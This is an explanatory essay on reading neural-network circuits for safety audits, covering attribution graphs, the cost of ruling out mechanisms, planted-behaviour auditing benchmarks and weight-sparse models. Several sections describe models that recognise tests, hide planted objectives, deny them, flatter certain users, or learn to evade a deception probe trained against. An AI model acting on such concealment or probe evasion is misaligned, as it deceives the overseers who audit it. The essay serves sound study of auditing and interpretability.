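# Question-driven versus exhaustive reading of circuits for safety purposes

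## What is a circuit explanation, and why is it hard for people to read?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Much of its recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training, not a programmer, produces the model's procedure for doing this, by adjusting billions of numbers until the predictions are good. The procedure is encoded in those numbers in a form that people can't simply read.

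A circuit is a set of a model's internal components, with the causal links between them, that produces a given behaviour. Researchers can now trace part of the computation behind a single answer and draw it as a circuit. Safety researchers would like to read these circuits because watching a model's behaviour often doesn't show whether it has picked up an objective that nobody intended, or whether its refusal to help with a dangerous request depends on something that a clever rewording would switch off. But the drawings are large and people read them slowly, which has led to a dispute about how much of a model safety work has to read.

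### Features and superposition

Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. The two main parts of a layer are attention, which moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes information within a position using units called neurons. A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a model by finding out what each neuron responds to and building up from there. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons, so that each neuron ends up serving many concepts.

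Researchers get around this by training a second network to re-express the model's activity in more legible units called features. A feature is a direction or unit in the activity that tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as the state of Texas. One such network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), rewrites the activity at some point in the model as a small number of active features from a very large set. People then label a feature by reading passages that activate it, so the label is an informed guess about what the feature responds to.

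An SAE lists the concepts present at one point in the model but does not show how the model computed one from another. For that, researchers use a related tool called a transcoder, which approximates the MLP's output from its input and can therefore replace it.

### Building one graph: Dallas, Texas, Austin

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full method for tracing circuits with transcoders. A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. The study's introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Haiku might do the same,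 or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training data, and it would answer "Austin" either way.

The work starts with a replacement model, an approximate copy of Haiku in which features replace the MLP layers. At each layer, the transcoder takes the model's running state *x* and computes feature activations *a* = JumpReLU(*Wx*), where *W* is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. It then estimates the MLP's output by multiplying the activations from that layer and all earlier ones by further learned weights and adding the results. Training penalises errors in this estimate, and it also penalises feature activity so that most features stay at zero most of the time. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

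The researchers treat attention differently. They run Haiku on the prompt, record which positions attended to which, and freeze those patterns, along with some scaling factors. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear, so contributions add and the tracing is well defined. However, the method does not explain why those attention patterns formed.

The copy is imperfect. In a smaller 18-layer test model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder, running unaided, reproduced the original's next token on only about half of the test prompts. For each prompt, they therefore add error nodes, which stand for whatever the features failed to capture. These make the copy's output match the original's exactly on that prompt. But nobody can interpret an error node, and no arrows lead into it, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

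The researchers can then calculate how strongly one feature influences another. The arrow from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* has the weight *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*), the source's activation times the strength of the linear connection between the two. The weights of all the arrows into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows.

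That is far too many, so an algorithm prunes the graph. It puts the normalised sizes of the arrows into a matrix *A* and computes *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …, which adds up influence along paths of every length. It then discards nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output. With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically reduced the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by about 20%. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

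Researchers then go through the surviving features by hand and group those that play a similar part into "supernodes". For instance, one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas. The legal aspect has no bearing on this prompt, so the researchers put the feature in the "Texas" supernode with the others. In the finished diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas" and "capital" leads to "say a capital" (features that make the name of a capital more likely as the next word), and both routes lead to "say Austin".

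All of this describes the copy. To find out whether Haiku itself works this way, Lindsey and colleagues ran interventions, changing an internal component to see what it causes. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features in Haiku, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most telling test, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

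This is good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate Texas step, but no evidence that Haiku uses only that step. In fact, the graph also contains direct arrows from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Showing that a mechanism is the only one is harder than finding it, partly because other components sometimes compensate for one that researchers suppress (self-repair).

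### What the reader is up against

The Dallas example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they caution that the figure is hard to quantify. They also describe their published cases as a sample biased by what their tools can detect.

In one failure, Haiku was asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, and it correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph mostly traces that answer to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model knew 1945 was right, because that information is in the attention patterns, which the method froze. In another case, Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for password-stealing malware in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody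 could trace where the refusal came from. This second failure should particularly worry safety auditors, because transcoders are likely to do badly on unusual inputs such as disguised requests.

Even when a graph yields an explanation, the explanation leaves much out. Lindsey and colleagues call their own diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) measures the loss for the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The full graph has 1,182 features. A public summary made by hand keeps 21 of them, in five groups, and only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes through those 21. The paper's automatic method keeps 458 features in eight groups and raises the share to 53%.

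Yet the short summary works nearly as well for controlling the model's answer. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the 49 other states and tried to change the model's answer to Austin by suppressing features tied to the original state and amplifying features from the Dallas graph. They succeeded for 38 states with the hand-made groups on the Dallas side, 40 with the automatic groups, and none with random features. So a summary can identify components that control the answer and still omit most of the computation, and whether that omission matters depends on what the reader wanted to know.

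Labels are another source of error. They are unusually easy to check for addition, because researchers can measure a feature's response to every pair of two-digit numbers. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found that they had made many mistakes by labelling features from text examples alone. For example, they had labelled a feature "a sum ending in 5" when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They expect the problem to be worse for something like the many gradations of refusal, where no such check is available.

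### How long a graph takes to read

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's plain-language account of the two studies, understanding a circuit takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues write that, when the method works, a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually see the overall picture within one to two hours, though validation can take longer. These shorter times are consistent with the first estimate if the "few hours" include some validation.

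Newer papers have not really updated these figures. Birardi and Paulo give about two hours per prompt for an experienced reader, based on a 2025 video panel that included Anthropic researchers. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give one to two researcher-hours for a full annotation and cite the March 2025 study. All of these figures come from the impressions of the people who built the method, who are presumably among its fastest users.

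Language models can now do part of the reading. In March 2025 Ameisen and colleagues reported that no automatic grouping method they tried was good enough. A year later, in *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that groups components by what drives them and what they affect, and describes each group in words. They scored each description by how well another model could use it alone to predict the group's measured behaviour. On state-capital prompts, machine-written descriptions of what drives a group scored about the same as human ones (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78), and machine-written descriptions of a group's effects on the output scored higher (0.81 against 0.65).

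Patel and colleagues used a simpler method, asking a language model to sort feature descriptions into groups. This cost roughly $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph and $0.60 for a dense one. For 97 of 100 prompts of the Dallas type, the sorting produced a group for the intermediate step, the state or country. On arithmetic, though, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about. The successes were in a small model, on a task whose answer was known beforehand, and a person who wants to rely on a machine-made summary in a new case still has to check it. This is the comprehension bottleneck, in which human time and understanding limit the use of circuit explanations, however cheaply machines generate them.

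### A trace of one run

After a reader has spent the two hours and the interventions have come out as predicted, the reader understands one of the model's predictions on one prompt. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from several organisations, compares attribution graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it does not directly give the procedure for *x* + *y*. Similarly, the Dallas graph covers the recall of one capital and leaves open how the model stores facts in general.

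Getting from traces to an algorithm takes many prompts and much further analysis. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 problems with operands from 0 to 99 and studied the connections among the features active on them. They found that Haiku has separate pathways for the approximate size of a sum and for its last digit, which combine to give the answer. Such success is unusual, and outside narrow domains the prompt-independent connections between features are mostly hard to interpret, because many link features that are never active together and so have no effect on what the model does.

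The features themselves can also make a circuit hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. A reader who has understood a "say 'during'" feature in one graph may therefore find different features with the same role in the next.

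### Two ways of reading

There are broadly two responses to this. Exhaustive reading means trying to explain all of a model's mechanisms, or all that could matter for safety, in a form people can understand. Question-driven reading means examining only the internals needed to answer a question fixed in advance, such as "Does Haiku pass through Texas on its way to Austin?" The swap with California largely answers that question, although most of the graph remains unread.

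The distinction between question-driven and exhaustive reading is easy to confuse with the one Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues draw between "supervised" methods, which test a specific hypothesis, and "unsupervised" methods, which generate hypotheses. Their distinction classifies tools, not the ways researchers use them. An attribution graph is unsupervised because nobody has to guess beforehand that a Texas feature will appear in it, but a researcher can still use one to answer a single question and then stop.

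Skilled human attention is scarce, so a safety standard that requires exhaustive reading may be impossible for any large model to meet. A standard that accepts answers to specific questions takes far less work to apply, but it may pass a model whose dangerous mechanism is in the part that nobody read.

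## Which safety questions need one finding, and which need everything else ruled out?

How much of a model someone has to read depends on what they want the answer for. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) recounts a similar idea from the philosophy of science, Bas van Fraassen's pragmatic view, which judges an explanation by how well it answers a particular question. In his account, asking why something happened means asking why it happened rather than some alternative. The Dallas experiments fit this account well, and each answers its own question independently of the other. Swapping in the "California" features helps explain why Haiku answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", and suppressing "say a capital" helps explain why it named a capital rather than something else.

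Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this kind of thinking to neural networks. They suggest that someone who wants to monitor or steer a model may need only a rough explanation, while someone who wants to guarantee its behaviour may need a much more precise one. That seems right, but a guarantee needs more than precision, because even a perfect account of one mechanism doesn't rule out a second one that nobody has looked for. Safety questions therefore also differ in how much of the model the answer has to cover, and it helps to distinguish four kinds.

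### Four questions about one worry

Suppose auditors suspect that a model recognises when people are testing it and behaves better then. They could ask any of the following questions.

| Kind of question | Example | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there a mechanism that recognises tests and changes the model's answers? | One such mechanism that interventions on the model itself confirm |
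| Cause | Did that mechanism produce the refusal in this particular test? | Interventions on this prompt that change the refusal when they target the mechanism, and leave it alone when they target comparable components |
| Absence | Is there no mechanism of this kind anywhere in the model? | A search that would have found the mechanism wherever it was and whatever form it took |
| Generalisation | If developers suppress the mechanism, will the model behave the same in tests and in ordinary use? | Random samples of the inputs in question, or an understanding of the model good enough to predict its behaviour on new ones |

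An auditor checking whether a model has a mechanism for recognizing tests doesn't know beforehand whether she will have to defend a claim that it exists or that it's absent. She can stop once she finds one, but if she finds none, she has to show that her search would have found one if it existed.

To find a mechanism, researchers have to show that the model uses a piece of information, not just that it contains it. Researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some fact off a model's internal activity. A probe that can tell test prompts from ordinary ones shows that the distinction is present inside the model, but the model might not use it. For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a pattern of activity as representing something only if the model also uses the information, so that removing it hurts the model's performance. To show this in the example, the auditors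 would have to alter the "this is a test" signal and see the answers change.

Questions about cause need care for a different reason. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for safety, give two scores for a set of components *S* and a behaviour. Write *M* for the model's score on the behaviour when it is intact. Then

- necessity = 1 − (score with *S* removed) / *M*
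- sufficiency = (score with everything except *S* removed) / *M*

A model may have two mechanisms that can each produce a refusal alone. If a researcher removes one by overwriting its activity with reference values, the model still refuses, so that mechanism's necessity is 0. If she keeps only that mechanism, the model also refuses, so its sufficiency is 1. A researcher who ran only the removal test would wrongly conclude that the mechanism played no part. Self-repair can produce the same misleading zero. A removal that changes the output is therefore much better evidence than one that doesn't.

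Both scores are averages over many prompts, and a mechanism that matters on average may have played no part in the refusal the auditors are looking at. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between asking why a model made one particular decision and how it solves a general class of problems. An attribution graph addresses the particular decision, and its findings can easily fail to generalise to the whole class. Barez and colleagues warn that circuits validated on curated test cases may compute differently on other inputs, and that steering vectors often work less well on tasks closely related to the ones they came from.

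### The price of a yes and the price of a no

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more work it takes to rule mechanisms out than to find one. The study covered attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, in seven language models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. In each experiment, the researchers ran a model on two prompts with different correct answers, copied the outputs of a few heads from the second run into the first, and checked whether the model now gave the second prompt's answer. They called a set of heads sufficient if copying their outputs worked on more than a chosen share of prompt pairs, such as 90%.

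One example is enough to establish the claim "some set of at most *k* heads is sufficient". He and colleagues established 220 of the 223 claims of this type that they tested, each with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. Some cases had as many as 10²⁶ possible sets, but this hardly affected the number of interventions needed, because they only had to test candidates from an earlier search. One claim about refusal took at most 200 interventions in each of five models.

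Showing that no smaller set is sufficient requires testing every smaller set. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions. Ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions, for between 56,280 and 165,600 pairs depending on the model. Larger sets would take many more, since a model with 56,280 pairs of heads has more than six million sets of three.

This is about as easy as ruling things out gets, because the researchers had a complete list of candidates and an exact test for each. A computer ran the tests, and nobody had to understand the 165,600 pairs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical paper on interpretability, cautions that collecting ever more exhaustive observations can produce description instead of explanation. That matters little when an auditor is checking that something is absent, because she needs coverage more than insight.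 But nobody can write down an equivalent list for hidden objectives. An objective might sit in attention, in the MLPs or in a combination of features that each look harmless, and there is no agreed test for ruling out each candidate.

He and colleagues also give a general condition for when experiments can settle a claim. It compares the model as it really is with the most similar model for which the claim would be false. *D* is the average information per experiment that distinguishes the two. If *D* is zero, no number of experiments can establish the claim. Otherwise, establishing it with an error rate of at most *α* takes at least log(1/*α*)/*D* experiments on average. At a 5% error rate, log(1/*α*) is about 3, so *D* = 0.01 would require an average of at least about 300 experiments.

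For an absence claim, the comparison is with a model that has the hidden mechanism but looks the same in every experiment the auditor can run. If the auditor examines only features, a mechanism that falls entirely within the error nodes may be invisible to her, in which case *D* is zero. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that a probe that gives the same reading for two different internal states can't show that either is absent. Barez and colleagues apply the point to replacement models. Not finding a deception circuit in the replacement model doesn't show that the original has none, because the two can produce the same outputs by different computations.

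### What a failed search is worth

A failed search is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the model has a hidden objective, and let *d* be the detection rate, the probability that the search finds such an objective if it exists. Assume for now that the search never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has a hidden objective after the search has found nothing is

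*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose *p* = 10%, so that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective. A search with a 75% detection rate finds 75 of them and clears the other 25, along with the 900 models that have no hidden objective. The probability that a cleared model has a hidden objective is then 25 in 925, or 2.7%. With a 30% detection rate, the search clears 70 models that have one, and the probability is 70 in 970, or 7.2%. An auditor could honestly report "we found nothing" in both cases, but the second search would have lowered the probability only slightly from 10%.

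False alarms weaken a null result further. If the 75% search also flags 30% of harmless models, it clears only 630 of the 900 harmless ones, and the remaining probability rises to 3.8%. This is a realistic worry, since the auditors in Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, at one stage flagged all three harmless models they were given.

An audit's detection rate depends on how a circuit is distributed and whether the auditors' tools can read it, as well as on the share of the model they examine. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that finds no deception circuit after analysing 30% of a model's computation. The circuit could be in the other 70%. If it is spread thinly over the whole model, the team might have come across part of it. If it is in a region that their tools can't read, they had no chance of finding it. A team that analyses 30% of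 a model could therefore have almost any detection rate.

The direct way to estimate the rate is to plant hidden behaviours in models and count how often auditors find them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and then trained not to admit it. The auditor, an AI agent, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat access, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. With the best extra tool, which generated many varied prompts for the model to continue, the figure was 58%.

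The success rates behind these averages vary widely. The same tool succeeded in about 87% of runs on one group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On another group, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing, the average over all the tools was only 22%. In the calculation above, a detection rate of 87% would leave a probability of 1.5%, and a rate of 22% would leave 8.0%. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training produces models most like the frontier models that auditors will face.

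The true rate could be higher or lower. The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model would probably do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this sort may leave unusually clear traces, so objectives that emerge more gradually could be harder to find. The agent also had to make ten guesses every time, so it could never report that it had found nothing. The benchmark therefore doesn't directly measure how often a real audit would wrongly clear a model.

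Training a model to conceal its objective makes the problem worse. Suppose the 10% prior is split equally between unconcealed objectives, which the search finds 75% of the time, and concealed ones, which it finds 30% of the time. After a failed search, the probability that either kind is present is 5.0%, and concealed objectives account for about 74% of that, up from half. Repeating the same search would therefore achieve less than it did the first time, because any remaining objective is probably the kind that the auditor's tools are worst at finding.

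An auditor also gets no warning that her detection rate is low. Mahran proves, in a simplified model of evaluation, that a system can draw finer distinctions than its evaluator and still respond exactly as if it didn't. A pass from an evaluator whose distinctions are too coarse for the task then looks the same as a pass from an adequate one. This result is about behavioural tests, and reading a model's internals can reveal distinctions that don't show in its answers. But an auditor who reads internals still has to know how often her tools would miss a mechanism that training had made hard to read. To measure that, she needs models with such mechanisms where the right answer is already known. Taylor and colleagues, who had ten models and one team of auditors, state that they cannot give quantitative detection rates.

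### What 200 clean prompts show

Questions of generalisation allow a more dependable calculation. Suppose developers suppress the test-recognition mechanism and then see no failures on 200 prompts drawn at random from those that users send. If the true failure rate is *r*, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *r*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 1.5%. The developers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. For *n* prompts without a failure, this upper bound is approximately 3/*n*.

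A service that handles a million requests a day could fail 15,000 times a day and still be consistent with the bound. Supporting a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 prompts with no failures. The bound also holds only for the distribution that the developers sampled from. It gives no information about prompts chosen by an adversary, who can keep looking until he finds the one phrasing in a billion that works. A random sample of ordinary traffic would almost never include an input like the malware request in scrambled spelling from the previous section.

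It also matters that the developers chose what to test before they drew the sample. If they tried 20 interventions, each with a true failure rate of 1.5%, on separate samples of 200 prompts and reported whichever one had no failures, each would have a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. He et al. measured a similar error in claims about circuits. When they scored every candidate set of heads on the same 100 prompts and accepted the claim if any set passed, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, compared with 16% when they used 2,000 prompts.

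Reading a circuit can show developers where to look for failures, which random sampling does badly, but they still have to look. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding partly as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. If developers know how a model recognises tests, they may be able to work out which new prompts would activate that mechanism. However, the prediction assumes that the same mechanism will determine the model's behaviour on those prompts and that no other will do so instead. That assumption is an absence claim, and it is hard to establish for the same reasons as other absence claims.

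### A hard case: "Is this model deceptive?"

This is the question safety researchers most want answered, and it mixes all four kinds. One AuditBench behaviour makes a good test. Some models give only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and treat everyone else normally. Suppose such a model praises a weak paper by an Anthropic researcher.

To show that this answer was deceptive, an auditor could first ask whether an assessment of the paper as weak exists in the model while it writes the praise. If it doesn't, the model may simply be mistaken. She could then test the cause by changing the features for the user's employer and seeing whether the criticism returns. If both tests come out positive, many people would call the answer deceptive. Others would insist on evidence that the model meant to mislead. That disagreement is partly about what "deceptive" means,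 which can't be settled by studying circuits. The model's self-reports are a poor substitute for these tests. When Sheshadri and colleagues used a steering vector to make their models more honest, the models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have.

If we call the model deceptive in general, we predict that it will do this again, perhaps telling other flattering lies to other people. Random sampling is a bad way to test that prediction. If one user in 10,000 mentions working at Anthropic, a sample of 200 conversations has about a 2% chance of including even one. In AuditBench, the agent rarely discovered this behaviour with ordinary chat access, and none of the tools that examined the model's internals helped. The tool that did help prompted the model to write the user's side of a conversation. It produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent followed this lead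 and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models. After that, the question was narrow, and reading a small part of the model could in principle answer it.

The claim "this model is not deceptive" rules out every form of deception on every input, and neither a search of the internals nor a set of clean prompts comes close to establishing it. Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors report only that they found no deception circuit in the part of the model they searched, such as the tenth of nodes and edges with the highest attribution scores. To judge how reassuring that is, a reader would also need to know which prompts the auditors used and how often the same search finds deliberately planted deception circuits.

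## Why do some researchers want the whole model explained?

An auditor with a complete, readable account of a model could rule out a hidden mechanism by searching the account for it. Nobody has such an account of any large language model, but some researchers think the field should keep working towards one.

### From pseudocode to a list of features

Daniel Filan, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), set out an early version of this aim in a blog post on "mechanistic transparency", which CHAI announced in June 2018. He wanted tools that would turn a trained network into something like pseudocode, an outline of an algorithm that a programmer can read without running the program. The outline could contain high-level steps such as "detect cats", as long as the tools could break each step down in the same way until the pieces were small enough for someone to work out with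 pen and paper within an hour. Replacing every step with its expansion also had to give back the original network, or one so similar that the differences don't matter. He suggested that, to be safe, developers should probably deploy the reconstructed network, since that is the one the outline explains exactly.

In a later essay, *an analytic perspective on ai alignment*, Filan explained that the purpose of this was to let developers check, before deploying a system, whether it was capable of causing human extinction and whether it might try. He doubted that testing could settle this, because developers can't simulate every situation a system will face. In one of his examples, a system behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Nobody had factored the number, so testers couldn't show the system its factors beforehand.

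The aim spread well beyond Filan. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review of the field, describes the goal as completely specifying a network's computation.

"Enumerative safety", an idea associated with Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah and his colleagues, expresses a similar hope in terms of features. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could show that dangerous ones are absent by checking a finite list, much like the exhaustive tests of attention heads in the previous section. Sparse autoencoders made the idea look more practical because they produce a list of features.

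However, the list of features would have to be complete, and an SAE always leaves some of the model's activity unexplained. A model also needs some representation of deception to follow the plot of a spy novel, so finding a deception feature doesn't show that the model deceives anyone. A more useful claim would be that the model's deception features never affect what it tells its developers. To establish that, researchers would need to know how the features connect as well as which features exist.

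### The present case

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues that the field shouldn't give up on full understanding. By then some researchers, including a team at Google DeepMind, had turned to narrower aims.

One reason some researchers want the whole model explained is that understanding a model can distinguish between hypotheses that fit its behaviour equally well. A model that is scheming (pretending to share its developers' goals while pursuing its own) may answer every test question exactly as an honest model would. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and therefore behave differently on new inputs.

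This is a good reason to look inside a model, but it doesn't show that anyone has to read all of it. The swap with California separated two hypotheses about the Dallas prompt without anyone having to read most of the graph. The comparison with debugging gives a better reason for reading more. A programmer who looks for a bug by printing a few values learns a little from each attempt, but with a proper debugger she often finds several wrong assumptions she didn't know she was making. Question-driven reading can miss assumptions like these because it can only test the ones somebody has thought to question.

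The author also expects understanding to carry over to future models, which will probably look very different from today's, and to help developers anticipate when a safety method will fail. A developer who knows why a method works can better predict which changes to the model would undermine it than one who only adjusted settings until it worked. These are predictions about models that don't exist yet, so the evidence for them has to come from smaller cases.

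One commenter on the essay adds that a signal of bad behaviour becomes less trustworthy as developers optimise against it, which many safety methods do. Suppose developers have a probe that detects deception, and they train the model to keep the probe's reading low. The model may stop deceiving, or it may learn to represent deception in a way the probe misses, and the reading is low in both cases. Developers can slow the signal's decline by using the reading to choose between training methods instead of training on it directly, but the commenter thinks the problem still limits how useful targeted tools can be.

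The commenter expects full understanding to be useful for longer, partly because developers could find out what had gone wrong and correct the cause. Full understanding may also make it harder for a model to hide computation, though this is uncertain. If an account were nearly complete, hidden computation would stand out as unexplained. But today's accounts all have large unexplained parts, such as error nodes, so hidden computation would not stand out among them.

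### Training models that are easier to read

The essay's main evidence of progress is OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), which trained new models to be easier to read instead of approximating an existing model with transcoders.

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how strongly one component affects another. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, nearly all of them are nonzero, so almost everything in one layer affects almost everything in the next. Gao and colleagues forced most weights to be zero by keeping only the largest in each matrix, ignoring sign, after each training step. They began with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed only about one in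 four activations at each location to be nonzero. With so few connections, a model has little room to spread one concept across many neurons.

Most of the models had eight layers, and all of them learned from Python code. To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one task, it has to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark, whichever matches the opening. An algorithm then searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each task. It gave every node *i* (such as a neuron or an attention channel) a switch *m*ᵢ, equal to 1 if the node stayed and 0 if it went, and adjusted the switches to minimise

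task loss + *λ* × (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + …)

The task loss falls as the model gives the correct continuation a higher probability, and *λ* is the penalty for each node kept. Switching a node off meant freezing it at its average value over the training data. The target task loss was usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.

Gao and colleagues found that, at any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well overall. They also tested whether the circuits were sufficient and necessary. The model could still do the task when they froze everything outside a circuit, but its performance collapsed when they froze only the circuit.

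The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies the mark's type to the end of the text, where the model uses it.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. An attention head estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head converts that average into a yes-or-no output. From this description, Gao and colleagues predicted two mistakes. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with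 only one. The model made both mistakes, and dense models of similar capability also made the long-list mistake.

This is the best support I know of for the essay's claims that understanding predicts failures and carries over to other models, though it concerns brackets, which are very different from scheming.

Gao and colleagues interpreted three sparse circuits by hand, spending about a researcher-day on each. They chose those three because they looked simple, and they could only partly interpret one of them, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. Their paper therefore supports a narrower claim than the essay's, which is that such circuits are often simple enough to understand fully in a day. An attribution graph takes less than a day, although it covers one prompt, while a sparse circuit covers a whole task.

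The readers also knew which task each circuit was for. Someone reading exhaustively would not know this, and would have to explain every connection a component has. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand it without starting from the task. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and other parts that the simplified description leaves out add 1,217. They think it would be difficult to trace that circuit without data from the task. So far, the study mostly shows that question-driven reading works on unusually legible models.

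*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, goes somewhat beyond chosen tasks. It covers two kinds of sparse model, one for code and one for simple stories, and finds that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, unlike the weights of dense models. But one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so a reader who had interpreted every weight would still have to work out what they do together.

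Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests of faithfulness are weaker than causal scrubbing. Under causal scrubbing, performance should not suffer when researchers replace any supposedly irrelevant component's value with its value on another input, or swap any two values that the explanation treats as equivalent. The essay says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests the field can devise. It presents this as a sign that researchers have a clear way to measure progress, but the result also means that no current explanation is complete by the field's own standards.

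Sparse models are more legible, but they also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They conclude that nobody will be able to build a frontier model this way, or fully interpret an existing one.

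They suggest getting some of the benefit for dense models by using "bridges", which translate between the activity of a dense model and that of a sparse model trained alongside it. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to a four-layer dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. For a frontier model, they propose doing this only for a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. That might be very useful to an auditor, but she would again have to choose her questions in advance.

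### Unexplained models with a few hundred parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, thinks the field has spent too little effort on completely explaining slightly complicated models. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and despite substantial effort it has failed to fully understand one with 432.

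ARC defines full understanding unusually precisely. An explanation must yield an estimate of the model's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC counts the "surprise" in the explanation in bits. A check that could equally well have come out either way adds one bit, and anything still surprising about the model's accuracy adds more. The explanation is complete if the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the model. This rules out explanations that just list what a large model does in every case, because the list would contain far too many surprises.

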